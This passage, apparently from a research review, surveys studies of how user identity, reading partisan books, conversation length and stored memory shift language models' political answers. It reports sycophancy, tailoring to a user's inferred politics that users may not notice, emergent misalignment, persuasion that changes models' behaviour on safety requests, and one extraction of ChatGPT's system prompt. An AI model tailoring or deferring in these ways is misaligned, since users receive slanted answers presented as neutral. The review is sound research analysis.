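The third signal, the user's biography, separates cue-following from persuasion more clearly. Macmillan-Scott and colleagues kept the survey question fixed and added a short biography of the user. When the biography stated the user's ideology, the difference between answers for liberal and conservative users ranged from 0.61 points for Claude Haiku 5.5 to 1.48 points for Qwen 3.6 27B. The user's race, gender, age and education had little effect. Persuasion can't explain the difference by ideology, because a user's being conservative is not a reason to think a policy is good.

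In *How Identity and Opinion Shape Political Sycophancy in LLMs*, Fu, Meng and colleagues (2026) separated the effects of a user's political identity and stated opinion. They wrote 450 short news items on American policy disputes, each with evidence for both sides, and asked 13 models to comment. Each prompt included the user's membership in one of nine political groups defined by Pew Research Center, a first-person opinion, both, or neither. A panel of three models, including two of the 13, scored each comment from −10 (far left) to +10 (far right).

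An identity label alone shifted all 13 models towards the views they associated with the labelled group. The rightward and leftward shifts were 15.8 points apart for Kimi-K2.5, an open model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, and 4.6 points apart for Llama 3.3 70B. When the user stated an opinion, Llama's gap was 10.3 points, while Kimi moved against the user, leaning left when the user argued for the right and right when the user argued for the left. Across the 13 models, those that responded most to identity tended to respond least to opinion, with a rank correlation of −0.76.

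A user's identity sometimes outweighed their stated opinion when the two conflicted. When a user from the group "Committed Conservatives" expressed a left-wing view, Kimi and GPT-OSS-120B moved right by almost 7 points. These models were responding to what such a user would typically think, even though this user had just said otherwise. The scoring models' ratings agreed less when both identity and opinion were present, so the exact size of these shifts is uncertain.

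The prompts account for some of the identity effect. They told the model that it was providing an analysis for a user with the given background, which can reasonably be read as a request to tailor the comment. They also told it not to mention that background. The resulting comments often looked balanced, so a user might not notice the tailoring. The scoring models classified 38% of comments as presenting only one position as defensible after a stated opinion, compared with 30% after an identity label and 18% with no signal.

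Fu and colleagues also gave five of the models a political persona through the system prompt. This changed the models' starting positions but hardly changed how far a user's identity or opinion then moved them. The result resembles the formula from Bigelow and colleagues, in which the starting point and later evidence add together.

A political book may contain both kinds of signal, because its arguments resemble a stated opinion and the choice of book is some evidence of the user's identity. That evidence is weaker than a biography that names an ideology, since a user who asks for a summary of Kirk may be a student, an opponent or a librarian. The experiments show that cues alone can shift answers, but not that cues caused the shifts after reading.

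### Where accommodation falls short

If models just fitted their answers to the user, they would accommodate left-wing and right-wing users equally. *User Attributes and Political Ideology Shape LLM Receptiveness in Online Political Debates* (Elbouanani, Taleb and colleagues, 2026) tested this in nearly 150,000 controlled conversations with four open models. Simulated users tried to persuade the model of a position over five turns, and the researchers recorded how often it adopted a user's argument.

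In one version, users of every political orientation defended both the progressive and the conservative answer to the same proposition. A left-wing user might oppose a tax rise because it burdens workers, and a right-wing user because it extends the power of the state. After the researchers adjusted for the position and other factors, models were 13.6 percentage points more likely to adopt a left-wing user's argument than a right-wing user's. When the position was conservative, models adopted the argument 37.0% of the time when it came from a left-wing user and 10.8% of the time when it came from a user on the radical right.

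The preference also persisted when two opposing users took part in the same conversation. In reconstructions of real debates from Debate.org, models preferred the left-wing participant in 61.3% of eligible comparisons and the right-wing participant in 32.7%. The real debates differed in topic and argument quality, so the controlled conversations are better evidence. But the controlled conversations also compare different arguments for the same position, and some kinds of reasoning may be more familiar to the models.

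The models therefore have political leanings that affect which speakers and arguments move them, and don't just mirror the latest speaker. Macmillan-Scott and colleagues found a related asymmetry: wording and premises favouring the side that liberals support moved answers by 0.74 points from the baseline, while those favouring the other side moved them by only 0.23.

This asymmetry is the opposite of the results for reading and for declared identity, where conservative material usually moves models further. If these models started on the left, as most do, they also had less room to move left, so conservative cues should have moved them further. Different kinds of cue may work differently, and a single tendency to please the user can't easily explain all these results.

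Kaur tested Llama 3.2 with an argument against each proposition in the same prompt as the question. The model's average answer moved towards agreement with the propositions instead of away from it, from −0.31 to 0.07 on a scale from −2 to 2.

### What changes inside a model that plays a role

A model's answers alone can't show whether it treats a claim as true or is only repeating what a character would say. In *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?*, Sturgeon, Africa and Black (2026) looked for this difference in models' internal activations, the numbers a model computes while processing text. They trained a probe, a simple classifier that takes these numbers as input, to tell 800 true statements from 800 false ones. They had models take on 15 historical roles, including Charles Darwin, and measured how the probe scored claims from the period.

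The comparison used pairs of claims on similar topics, both now known to be false. Darwin would have accepted one claim in each pair, such as that a substance called the luminiferous aether carries light, and rejected the other. If playing Darwin changes what a model treats as true, the probe should score the claims he would have accepted much closer to true statements than the claims he would have rejected.

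Some models received a prompt describing the role. Others received up to 32 biographical questions and answers that never named the person, which is closer to picking up a cue from reading. In both cases, the probe scored the claims Darwin would have accepted slightly higher than the ones he would have rejected, but still close to other false statements. Neither neutral facts of the same length nor a shuffled mixture of facts about other people reproduced the difference, so the small internal effect came from the character and not from the length of the text. The reading study did not make this comparison.

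Sturgeon and colleagues also tested whether models would defend the claims when challenged. They placed a claim in the model's own earlier turn, then had the user say that many experts disagreed and ask whether it was sure. After light training on in-character answers, Llama 3.3 70B defended the character's false beliefs only 14.2% of the time, compared with 64.9% for true statements that the character would also have accepted, so it was not simply retracting whatever was challenged. It often retracted the false claim while continuing to speak as the character.

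Training can produce a deeper change. The researchers compared these roles with emergent misalignment, in which training on narrow harmful data, such as bad medical advice, makes a model behave badly in many other areas. Llama models trained this way defended false claims 56% of the time and reasoned from them 82% of the time, and their probe scores moved more than five times as far as after the light role training. A model that had changed its position would presumably resemble these models more than the ones playing roles.

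These results favour the cue view for role-play, but they may not carry over to political reading, for two reasons. First, a model told to be Darwin has an explicit role, while a model summarising Kirk does not. Second, the probe was trained on factual statements, and "abortion should be legal" is not true or false in the same way. The researchers add that their probe may partly track how plausible or coherent a statement is. Factual claims that divide the parties, such as whether a higher minimum wage costs jobs, would make a better test for political texts.

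*Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation* (2026) replayed pre-written conversations to Google's Gemma, including one in which an assistant describes the spiritual power of chakras and eventually calls itself a god. The model's internal representations of general facts stayed roughly stable, but those for questions related to the conversation changed dramatically. Context alone can therefore change a model's internal representations as well as its words, at least on the subject under discussion. However, the probe used to read those representations might have been tracking what counts as true within the conversation, which would again be a form of role-play.

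### Telling an adopted voice from a changed position

A researcher could leave the book in the context and change the cue that follows it. They could ask the gun control question in its original form, with a note that a progressive colleague will use the answer, and with an instruction to set the book aside. If either added line reverses the shift, the model was probably fitting its answer to a reader or a document. This isn't conclusive, because a model whose position had changed might also drop it to please a new user. The researcher would need to measure how much the same line changes the answer when the model has read nothing.

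A better test would separate the arguments from the cue. A progressive critic's fair summary of Kirk contains his main arguments but signals a different kind of author, while a conservative politician's fishing memoir gives the cue with few of the arguments. If the summary moves answers to the right and the memoir doesn't, the arguments are causing the shift. The opposite result would support the cue view. Researchers could then challenge the model's new answer and give it a task that depends on that answer, such as drafting a budget for gun law enforcement, as in the tests by Sturgeon and colleagues.

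The contrast between a voice and a position also assumes that the model has a position of its own to return to. Its usual answers come from another character, the helpful assistant that developers train it to play. Törnberg and Schimmel argue that political audits partly capture how a model accommodates the auditor it infers. If so, even the answer it gives before reading the material is a response to a cue. The original answer is then the one the model gives under ordinary conditions, and there is no special reason to treat it as what the model really thinks. Researchers can still measure how many different conditions leave that answer unchanged.

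Whether a model has changed its beliefs or is following cues may make no immediate difference to the people its actions affect. If a model turns a traveller away at a border checkpoint, the immediate result is the same whether the model has changed its position or is acting like a conservative official. Researchers can't tell the two apart from actions either, since a model playing that official would choose the official's actions as well as the official's words. After reading, Grok 4's behaviour measures changed almost as often as its stated beliefs (23.3% against 27.2%), which fits both explanations.

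Whether cues or arguments cause a shift matters for predicting when it will happen. If cues cause it, a user's description of themselves or ten sentences from a book could have as much effect as the whole book, and limiting how much a model reads would do little to prevent it. If arguments cause it, the same ideas should shift answers no matter who presents them, and a balanced reading list should help prevent it.

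## Does more context move answers further, and which answers move?

Researchers can test whether a cue is enough to shift a model's answers or whether the arguments matter by asking the same questions after different amounts of reading. If a cue is enough, the first few pages of Kirk should have most of the effect and the remaining chapters should add little, whereas each chapter could add something if the arguments matter. Researchers also need this comparison to establish drift, because drift has to grow as context accumulates.

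A shift doesn't need any accumulation. Macmillan-Scott and colleagues produced one just by changing a contested term in the question.

### What the curve could look like

Suppose a researcher asks a model the gun control question after it has read 5,000, 20,000 and 80,000 tokens of a conservative book. The shift in its answers could grow at each step, jump at 5,000 tokens and then stay level, or jump and later fade.

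If the effect grows steadily with more context, that fits the view that exposure really changes a model's stances, because a longer text contains more arguments. An early jump followed by a plateau fits the cue view, because a model may need only a few pages to recognise a conservative book. If the answers are merely unstable, the share that changes should reach the noise floor after any interruption and stay there, and the changes should have no consistent political direction. A return to baseline would suggest that the effect depended on something temporary, such as the subject of the latest chapter.

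The curves don't clearly distinguish between the views. Evidence with diminishing returns, as in the formula from Bigelow and colleagues, also produces a curve that flattens. Long texts may also disturb answers more than short ones, whatever their politics, so larger shifts after longer texts could still reflect instability unless neutral texts of the same lengths shift answers less.

The total number of changed answers can also grow steadily when no single answer changes gradually. Suppose ten answers each flip once and stay flipped, one after 5,000 tokens, another after 10,000, and so on. The total then rises steadily with length. If all ten flip within the first 5,000 tokens, the total jumps and levels off. The curve for a whole questionnaire therefore depends on how close each answer was to changing before the model read anything.

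### More political text

Geng and colleagues gave four commercial models 5,000, 20,000 or 80,000 tokens of a book (80,000 tokens is about 60,000 English words). Longer readings of the two conservative works, *Mandate for Leadership 2025* and Kirk's *The Conservative Mind*, generally produced larger shifts in the models' answers. The two progressive works were the philosopher Jürgen Habermas's *The Structural Transformation of the Public Sphere* and the economist Amartya Sen's *Development as Freedom*. With these, shifts usually appeared early, and if none did, the answers generally stayed stable even after much longer readings.

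The conservative results are the most direct evidence that political reading causes drift, but the researchers chose these four works because they had already shown changes, so the results can't show how often a book has a cumulative effect. The choice may also have exaggerated the growth in drift, because a book can stand out partly by chance. If the researchers reused the long readings that had made a book stand out, chance would have raised the last point on its curve but not the earlier ones.

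Longer readings also differ in content. If the short readings came from the start of each book, a model that read 5,000 tokens of *Mandate for Leadership* saw little beyond the opening, while one that read further reached proposals for specific government departments. The later pages may shift more answers because they cover the survey's subjects rather than because they lengthen the context. Researchers could check this by drawing passages at random from the whole book for each length.

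The effect of progressive works may have plateaued early because GPT-5 started with only 11 conservative answers that could change.

Grok 4's results on short extracts look more like a large initial shift that then levels off. When it read only the sentences most relevant to each topic, ten sentences from the conservative works had most of the effect of a whole book. Ten from the progressive works produced a shift of 63.3%, and 200 produced 73.3%. If each figure comes from 30 answers, the extra 190 sentences changed only three more answers, although those sentences were less relevant than the first ten. DeepSeek-V3.1 changed between one and four answers whatever the number of sentences, with no clear trend.

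Geng and colleagues also varied the length of conversations, but in theirs another model deliberately tried to change the views of GPT-5 or Claude Sonnet 4 on safety requests and moral dilemmas. Over two to ten rounds, stated beliefs moved early and then levelled off, while behaviour kept changing. In the main persuasion results, which used ten rounds of factual arguments, GPT-5 changed 72.7% of its stated beliefs and its behaviour on 43.3% of measures. For Claude, the figures were 27.2% and 37.8%.

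The researchers suggest that longer conversations give models more opportunities to adapt their actions. The behaviour measures may also have started further from the point where they would flip. Either way, stopping after two rounds would have underestimated the change in behaviour. This may not carry over to reading, because a book can't respond to the model's objections as a persuader does.

None of these tests could detect a return to baseline, because the researchers measured beliefs immediately after the reading or conversation. They leave whether the shifts persist or decay to later work. A simple extension would have the model read Kirk, then a geology textbook, and answer the questions again after each.

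### Longer histories without political text

*AMEL* contains a larger test of context length, using non-political judgments. Twelve models answered yes or no to whether code was ready for use, whether a comment was appropriate, and whether a meal was healthy. Each item appeared either alone or after 5, 10, 20 or 50 earlier judgments in the same conversation. These histories were either one-sided, with 90% of the earlier answers "yes" or 90% "no", or balanced, with equal numbers of each. Most models judged every item ten times in each condition, which made it possible to compare the share of "yes" answers instead of single answers.

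The history changed a model's usual answer in 15.3% of cases, including some noise. The length of the history made almost no difference to the bias, which changed by only about 0.2 percentage points between 5 and 50 earlier judgments, according to the fitted line. With balanced histories, however, the bias grew with length by a small but statistically significant amount. The test included no history shorter than five judgments, so the effect may have levelled off after the first judgment or only after the fifth.

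An early plateau was common in these results, but Llama 3.2 3B, a small open model, was an exception. In a separate test on code, as the number of judgments increased from 5 to 50, its probability of answering "yes" rose by another 4 percentage points when the judgments were mostly negative and by another 13 points when they were mostly positive.

The direction of the bias is less certain than the flatness of its curve. *AMEL* interprets its negative average score as a push towards "no". But under the paper's own formula, a negative score after a mostly negative history means that "no" became less common. The separate test on code supports this second reading, since "yes" became more likely in both models tested, after both kinds of one-sided history. If the second reading is right, these models weren't copying the majority verdict, and the flat curve is weaker evidence that they had recognised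 a pattern.

The paper also reports that the position of earlier judgments doesn't matter. Five one-sided judgments shifted answers by 36 to 39 points, whether they were placed at the start, at the end or throughout an otherwise balanced history of 50 judgments. But 50 balanced judgments alone shifted the same two models by 30 and 45 points on the same items, an average of about 38, so the five one-sided judgments may have added nothing in any position.

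A control with 50 factual questions and answers, such as the capital of France, shifted the two models by only 5 and 18 points, so most of the effect came from having made earlier judgments rather than from the length of the conversation. If a researcher asks all 51 policy questions of a political test in one conversation, the earlier answers might also shift the later ones before the model has read any book.

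Ordinary work can also affect how a model presents itself. *CONTEXTECHO* (Ding, Yu and colleagues, 2026) studied 57 long working sessions, mostly software projects, that volunteers had donated. The researchers copied each session at several points, asked each copy an unrelated question, such as what its favourite programming language was, and then discarded the copy so that the question couldn't influence the rest of the session. For comparison, they replaced the real session with meaningless filler text of the same length and turn structure.

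In the main comparison, 23 models received either filler or text from one real session of 1,242 user turns. A model typically said it had no preferences after filler, but after the real session it might choose Python and explain why. A judge model scored how closely each answer matched the usual reserved assistant, on a scale from 0 to 3. The gap between filler and the real session was at least 0.30 points for 17 of the 23. It averaged 0.83 for Claude Haiku 4.5 and was close to zero for Claude Opus 4.1.

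Across the 57 sessions, the change was already present at the first checkpoint, a tenth of the way through, and shrank slightly afterwards. By this report's definition, that is an early shift and not drift, although Ding and colleagues call it persona drift. Text from unrelated sessions had a comparable effect, so the kind of text mattered more than a particular project's history. The main tests showed the model only about 30,000 characters at each checkpoint, which might have hidden an effect of length, but a repeat with the full sessions showed the same pattern.

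The size of the change is uncertain. Five judge models scored the answers from the full set of sessions, and their scores differed even on the direction of the average change. Their combined estimate was about 1% of the scale. The scores were consistent about which models changed more, and a measure based on word counts and formatting showed a similar shift in the main session. In a September 2026 extension, Claude Opus 5 changed by 1.20 points and GPT-6 hardly changed.

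This evidence suggests another way a political answer could change, though it doesn't show that coding moves a model to the left or right. After hours of programming, a model that has become readier to state preferences might pick a side on gun control when it would have declined to in a new conversation. That would count as a shift on an open-ended question, even though the model might have given the same answer to a forced-choice question in both conversations.

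### Answers that settle

Some researchers argue that a plateau is what one should expect from long conversations. Dongre, Rossi and colleagues (2025), in *Drift No More?*, measured how far a model moved away from its assigned goal. At each turn, they compared its word probabilities with those of GPT-4.1, which served as the reference. Their measure, KL divergence, is zero when the two sets of probabilities are identical and rises as they differ. They then fitted a line to the change from one turn to the next:

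D(t+1) − D(t) = a + bD(t)

D(t) is the divergence at turn t. If b is negative, the divergence tends to fall when it is above −a/b and rise when it is below. For example, if a is 4 and b is −0.2, the balance point is 20, so a divergence of 10 would rise by 2 on the next turn and a divergence of 30 would fall by 2.

The researchers found such levels in three open models, including an estimated 20.4 for Llama-3.1-8B. Reminding the model of its goal lowered this to 17.6. However, b is also negative when a value merely fluctuates around a fixed level, because a lower reading is likely to follow an unusually high one. In that case, a negative b is still evidence against growth, but not of a force that pulls the model back. The conversations lasted only about eight to ten turns, so the study could also have missed slow growth.

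The method would miss some political drift. GPT-4.1 saw the same conversation as the model under test, so if a partisan book moved both models equally, the divergence between them would hardly change. The tasks also involved following instructions, such as keeping to three bullet points or playing an airline customer with a particular goal.

PoliticsBench, the political role-play test from Khetan and Khetan, ran eight models through 20 four-stage scenarios. In one scenario, the authorities install cameras to stop muggings, a privacy group asks the character to sue, crime falls, and the police then wrongly treat the character as a suspect. Three judge models scored the responses on a scale from −100 (right) to +100 (left).

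On a scale 200 points wide, the models moved an average of 0.61 points to the left between the first and last stages. Grok moved furthest, 8.44 points to the right, but even that may mean little because the paper gives three different overall scores for Grok, ranging from −22.7 to −7.8. The models did take firmer positions. On a scale from 0 to 5, commitment rose from 3.08 for a direct political question to 4.75 in the third stage, where the scenario includes a deadline and a question about what is non-negotiable.

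PoliticsBench is less likely to produce a large shift than reading partisan text. Its scenarios present competing pressures over four exchanges, while Kirk argues in one direction for hundreds of pages. The models never answered the same question twice, so a real shift could be confused with the effect of a new prompt. Averaging over 20 scenarios also lets movements to the left and right cancel. PoliticsBench gives some evidence that continuing a political conversation doesn't by itself move models to one side, but it doesn't contradict the reading results.

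### Which answers move

In *AMEL*, the earlier judgments had the most effect on items that the model answered inconsistently without a history. The average bias was about 14 points where those answers had been most divided, and about 4 points where they had all been the same. Noise alone would make divided answers vary more, but it wouldn't move their average in a consistent direction. The result matches the prediction that an influence of a given size will change the answers to close questions first.

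Closeness to the tipping point only partly explains which answers move, because some never flip. In *Not All Answers Are Contextually Persuadable*, Hu, Luo and colleagues (2026) asked six small open models factual questions and repeated the same claim about the answer up to 1,000 times in the prompt. Some answers changed almost at once, some changed only after many repetitions, and some didn't change at all.

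The explanation is attention, the operation a model uses to combine information from earlier text. Attention takes a weighted average, so repeating a sentence increases its share of the average but can't raise that share above 100%. In a simplified example, suppose the original question has a weight of 10 and each copy of the claim has a weight of 1. The copies make up 50% of the total after ten repetitions, 91% after 100 and 99% after 1,000. An answer that flips when the copies reach 40% will change after seven repetitions, and one that flips at 95% will change after 190. If even a share of 100% isn't enough, no number of repetitions will change the answer.

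Hu and colleagues prove that a model's internal state approaches a limit as the repetitions increase, assuming, among other things, an unlimited context window. They estimate this limit for each question and use it to predict whether the answer will change. At 1,000 repetitions, the predictions were right 80% to 86% of the time on average, depending on whether the change was from right to wrong, wrong to right, or between two wrong answers.

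The proof covers only exact repetition, so it doesn't imply that the effect of a book must level off, since each chapter of Kirk can add a new argument or example. The proof does suggest that a slogan appearing hundreds of times in a context may have no more effect than one appearing a few dozen times, and that a long reading can leave some answers unchanged for reasons other than weak arguments.

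Whether an answer moves may also depend on how it relates to the model's other answers. Dies, Fitelson and Eliassi-Rad (2026), in *Toward a Graded Measure of Belief Stability in Large Language Models*, describe a model that is equally confident that Paris is in France and that Oslo is in Norway. If the model also finds it plausible that Oslo is in Sweden, its belief about Oslo is more fragile. To measure a belief's stability, they consider the other statements that the model doesn't reject. Stability is the share of those statements that, when the model takes them as given, leave its confidence in the belief above a threshold. If 80 out of 100 do, the stability is 0.8.

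The researchers matched beliefs that had similar probabilities but different stability, then challenged each one three times. The less stable beliefs moved more in 30 of 36 combinations of model and subject. The typical difference was only one to three percentage points per challenge, and in 24 of the 36 combinations the confidence interval included zero. The test counted movement in either direction, so a belief could score highly by becoming stronger.

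Dies and colleagues used facts about cities, medicines and word meanings. Political answers may depend on one another more than those facts do, since a view on gun control can draw on views about policing, crime and individual rights. If the same pattern holds, a book that never mentions guns could change the gun control answer by changing which claims about those other subjects the model treats as true. Researchers could test this by measuring the stability of all 51 policy answers before the reading and checking whether the least stable ones change first.

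## Stored memories and later political answers

The shifts measured so far took place within a single context, but persistent memory can bring part of that context into a later session. A user who asked for a summary of Kirk's book in March may ask about gun control in June, and the June prompt may include a note that the user is interested in conservative thought. The note has fewer than ten words, compared with tens of thousands in the book, so the book's effect on the later answer depends on what the memory system keeps and how the model uses it.

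### How a memory gets into a later prompt

A model first extracts details that may be useful later, such as "the user is vegetarian", either during a conversation or after it. The first version of ChatGPT's memory, from 2024, usually saved a detail only after a strong cue, such as a request to remember a travel date. OpenAI's *Dreaming* (2026) describes its replacement, a background process that draws on many past conversations and includes details the user never asked it to keep.

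The system then stores these details as ordinary text, either as a list of statements or as a profile that it rewrites over time. In OpenAI's example, a note that the user is going to Singapore in July later becomes a note that the user went there. Rewriting can lose information. Dabas, Jeong and colleagues (2026), in *Memory-Induced Tool-Drift in LLM Agents*, tested three widely used memory frameworks and found that they often stored a user's preference as a general instruction, without the circumstances in which the user had expressed it. If a student asks for the conservative case against gun control for a seminar, the system could record that the user "prefers conservative arguments".

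The simplest memory systems use every stored memory in each new session. Others compare the new question with each stored statement and retrieve the closest matches. According to OpenAI's *Memory in ChatGPT*, ChatGPT looks for relevant context when it is likely to improve a response, and may also use memories to write its web search queries. OpenAI's examples are location and diet, but a political memory could also affect which sources a search finds.

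Finally, the system puts the chosen text into the prompt, usually before the user's question. Pulipaka, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *PersistBench*, write the simplest case as

p = [M ∥ q]

where M is the set of stored memories, q is the new question, and ∥ means that one text follows the other. M has the same role as c, the added text, in the formula from Geng and colleagues, so a memory can affect an answer only in the ways that any other text in the context can.

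Embrace The Red's *How ChatGPT Remembers You*, a security researcher's blog post from May 2025, reconstructed ChatGPT's system prompt at the time. Besides saved memories, the prompt contained notes on how the user liked answers to look, topics from past conversations, facts about the user, and about 40 recent chats. The researcher asked ChatGPT to print its own instructions, a method that can produce invented items, and checked the results on two accounts. OpenAI has since redesigned the system.

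A political cue can survive in several places after the user deletes the conversation it came from. A saved memory is separate from the chat, so deleting the chat doesn't necessarily delete the memory. If the user uploaded Kirk's book, the file may remain in their library, which ChatGPT can also draw on. The option "Don't mention this again" reduces later references to a topic but leaves the original source in place. ChatGPT can list the sources behind a personalised answer, but OpenAI warns that the list may not show every factor.

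Anthropic's assistant Claude also saves memories, either on its own or on request. Each project has a separate memory, so a politics seminar and a household budget kept as separate projects would not share memories. Anthropic's *Claude's memory works everywhere, and you decide what's in it* describes a setting that users must turn on before Claude saves anything on sensitive topics. This setting would limit political memories only if political views count as sensitive.

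### The user's views and the model's own reading

The same session could produce the memories "The user opposes gun control" and "the assistant summarised *The Conservative Mind* and explained its case for inherited institutions". The first describes the user, and adjusting a later answer to match it is a form of sycophancy or, viewed more favourably, personalisation. The second records what the model read and wrote. If it changed a later answer, the effect would be closer to the belief drift that Geng and colleagues describe, but carried across sessions.

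Nearly all the research concerns memories of the user, which may be partly because products have mostly stored those. In the 2025 version of ChatGPT that Embrace The Red examined, the list of recent chats contained everything the user had typed but none of ChatGPT's replies. The software developer Simon Willison had worried that memory would carry bad context from one chat into the next, but concluded that leaving out the replies greatly reduced this risk.

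That protection is incomplete. If the user pastes a passage of Kirk into the chat, it is part of the user's message, so it could be stored even if the model's summary of it is not. In describing its newer background process, OpenAI doesn't specify whether the process draws on the model's replies. Anthropic says that what comes up during a task in Cowork, its tool for delegated work, carries over to ordinary chat. Storing the model's replies could matter, because in *AMEL*'s experiments a model's own earlier judgments affected its later ones, at least within one conversation.

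The two kinds of memory can also get mixed up when a model writes the note. A request for a summary of Kirk shows what the user wanted the model to read, but a careless note records it as something the user believes.

### Party cues in ChatGPT's memory

Karadal and Keküllüoğlu (2025), in *Prioritize Economy or Climate Action?*, gave ChatGPT, then running GPT-4o, two sets of four opinions, each suggesting a political party without naming it. The Republican set consisted of prioritising gun rights, opposition to legal abortion, opposition to diversity programmes and concern about vaccination. The Democratic set consisted of the opposite positions. They entered each set separately as saved memories and as custom instructions, a settings box where users describe themselves. Including a blank account for comparison, they collected five answers to each of eight questions.

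Getting the opinions into ChatGPT's memory was harder than expected. ChatGPT saved nothing when the researchers repeated the statements ten times, so they discussed each topic with it until it saved a note. It saved support for abortion rights after eight messages, then support for diversity programmes and for gun control after one message each. Among the Republican views, it saved opposition to abortion after five messages and then support for gun rights. But it saved nothing after 20 messages against diversity programmes or ten expressing concern about vaccination, and it kept offering counterarguments. It saved those two views only when the researchers told it to remember them.

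This suggests that a memory system can filter political views unevenly before they can affect an answer. The evidence comes from one account for each party, and the topics came up in different orders, so chance could explain some of the unevenness. The evidence also concerns the older system of saved notes.

The stored opinions appeared to influence answers on other subjects. When asked for three ways to improve America, ChatGPT with the Republican custom instructions recommended finishing physical border barriers and enforcing immigration law, although none of the four opinions mentioned immigration. When asked how to improve the world, it recommended church programmes and secure borders. With the Democratic instructions, it recommended universal education and action on climate change, much as the blank account did. The memory versions differed less sharply. With Republican memories, the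 advice on improving America included teaching national history and supporting local business, but did not mention border barriers.

The effect extended to topics the user never raised, which fits the cue view, but it varied widely between questions. Every version described the effects of climate change in similar terms and supported voter registration, and the choice of news stories was unrelated to party.

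The study did not properly measure how much ChatGPT's answers vary when the stored memories stay the same. ChatGPT answered most questions once per condition, and when the researchers repeated the request for news on another day, the same account mostly returned different stories. The researchers measured the similarity of two answers by dividing the number of distinct words they share by the number of distinct words that appear in either. The two Republican conditions averaged 0.23, slightly below the 0.24 between Republican and Democratic memories. If the stored party had determined the wording, the two Republican conditions should have been more alike. The two Democratic conditions averaged 0.30, and both were about as similar to the blank account as to each other, which the researchers connect to ChatGPT's left lean. Layout may also have affected these figures, because the account with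 Republican memories received some answers in short paragraphs while other accounts received headings and bullet points.

### Two weeks of real conversations

Most users state their politics much less neatly than invented personas do. Jain, Park and colleagues (2026) collected real conversation histories for *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs*. For two weeks, 38 American students used a chatbot running GPT-4.1 Mini for whatever they would normally ask, each in one continuous conversation. They averaged 90 queries each, and their histories averaged about 34,000 tokens. Seventeen students called themselves liberal or very liberal, 11 conservative or very conservative, and 10 moderate.

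The researchers measured two kinds of sycophancy. One, agreement sycophancy, is excessive approval of the user. To test for it, they adapted ten Reddit forum posts whose writers were in the wrong, according to readers. They then asked five models for advice as though the student were the writer. A response counted as sycophantic if it didn't suggest that the user had done anything wrong. A judge model classified the responses and matched the majority of three human annotators 81.5% of the time.

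Each model answered with no context, with a student's full history, and with a memory profile that a model had distilled from that history. The changes below are in percentage points.

| Model | Sycophantic with no context | Change with full history | Change with memory profile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 36% | +2 | +33 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 30% | +12 | +45 |
| GPT-4.1 Mini | 73% | +4 | +16 |
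| Llama 4 Scout | 61% | +25 | not significant |
| GPT-5.1 | 41% | not significant | not significant |

For three of the five models, a short profile had a much larger effect than the whole conversation it came from, so length clearly isn't what matters there. But only the profile came with an instruction to personalise the answer, and Jain and colleagues suspect that this instruction may matter more than the information about the user. Testing a profile without the instruction, and the instruction with an empty profile, would separate the two effects.

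The study also had something close to a neutral-text control, made of unrelated synthetic conversations of the same length as each student's history. These raised agreement by 5 points for GPT-4.1 Mini, 9 for Gemini and 15 for Llama. Most of the effect of the full history on the first two models therefore needed no information about the user at all. (Llama's figures are less reliable, because the researchers had to exclude many contexts that made it produce gibberish.)

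The second kind, perspective sycophancy, is relevant to politics because it means reflecting the user's viewpoint too closely, which a model can do without praising anyone. Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-4.1 Mini each explained one policy that the American government could adopt on topics such as abortion, immigration and taxes. The students saw two explanations side by side in random order, one written with their history in the context and one without, and rated from 1 to 4 how close each was to their own political views. This test used only the full histories, so it doesn't show how a memory profile would affect political answers.

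Adding the history did not significantly change the ratings by itself, but ratings were higher when the model could work out the student's politics. The researchers asked each model to guess, and the students scored the guess from −2 (very inaccurate) to +2 (very accurate), with 0 if the model declined to guess. For each extra point of accuracy, the similarity rating was 0.20 higher for Claude and 0.12 higher for GPT-4.1 Mini on a four-point scale. A very accurate guess was therefore associated with a rating 0.40 higher for Claude and 0.24 higher for GPT-4.1 Mini than no guess.

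This is what we would expect if the models tailored their explanations to the user they inferred, and it matches the identity effects that Fu and colleagues found with explicit labels. But it is only a correlation. Students whose politics were easy to guess may have talked more about politics, so the arguments in the history, rather than a guess about the student, might have affected the answers. The models also made their guesses in response to a separate question, so we don't know whether they made the same guess while explaining a policy.

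The students rated the two explanations differently 48% of the time, but some of those differences may not be due to the history. The prompt asked for any one policy, and a model can easily name a different policy on a second attempt with no history. Comparing two explanations written without context would have shown how often the ratings differ anyway.

The ratings are relative to each student, so they don't show whether a model moved left or right. If its answers to liberal students moved left and its answers to conservative students moved equally far right, the average shift would be near zero even though every student received a slanted answer. A company that monitored only its model's average political score would miss this.

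### Cases designed to make memory fail

PersistBench tests a stricter idea, which Pulipaka and colleagues call memory-induced sycophancy. The questions call for a neutral, factual answer that doesn't depend on who is asking, and the model fails if a stored belief or attribute of the user inappropriately leads it to defer to that belief or reinforce it. For example, a model might have a memory that the user thinks minimum wages destroy jobs, and the user might ask what economists have found.

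To build the cases, one model wrote sets of memories, each with a matching question, and a search procedure repeatedly varied the sets that caused the most failures in three target models. The researchers tested the best candidates on three further models, added irrelevant memories to make each set more realistic, and had people check every case. This produced 200 sycophancy cases, 200 cases in which a memory from one area of life might wrongly influence an answer about another, and 100 in which using the memory was appropriate. The sets contained ten memories on average.

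Of the 18 models tested, GPT-5.2 had the lowest sycophancy failure rate, at 59%. Llama 3.3 70B failed 82% of the cases, Claude Sonnet 4.5 83.5%, Claude Opus 4.5 87.5% and GPT-4o 88%. The other 13 failed between 94% and 100%, with Grok 4 and Gemini 3 Pro among the three that failed every case. The median failure rate was 97.8%. Failures fell substantially when the memories were disabled, so the difficulty of the questions alone doesn't explain them.

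Forty of the sycophancy cases concerned ideological beliefs. The average failure rate on these was 92.8%, close to the rates for professional and cultural beliefs. Political memories seem to influence answers about as much as other memories of a user's beliefs, though the paper doesn't report party politics separately.

These rates are a poor measure of how often memory distorts ordinary answers, because the search selected cases that cause failures. The scoring rule raises them further, because each model answered each case three times and failed it if any answer was bad. If every answer had the same independent chance f of being bad, the chance of failing a case would be 1 − (1 − f)³, and an f of 58% would produce a failure rate of 92.8%. Since some cases are harder than others, the true share of bad answers on the ideological cases lies between 58% and 92.8%. For GPT-5.2 on all sycophancy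 cases, the same reasoning gives a range from 26% to 59%.

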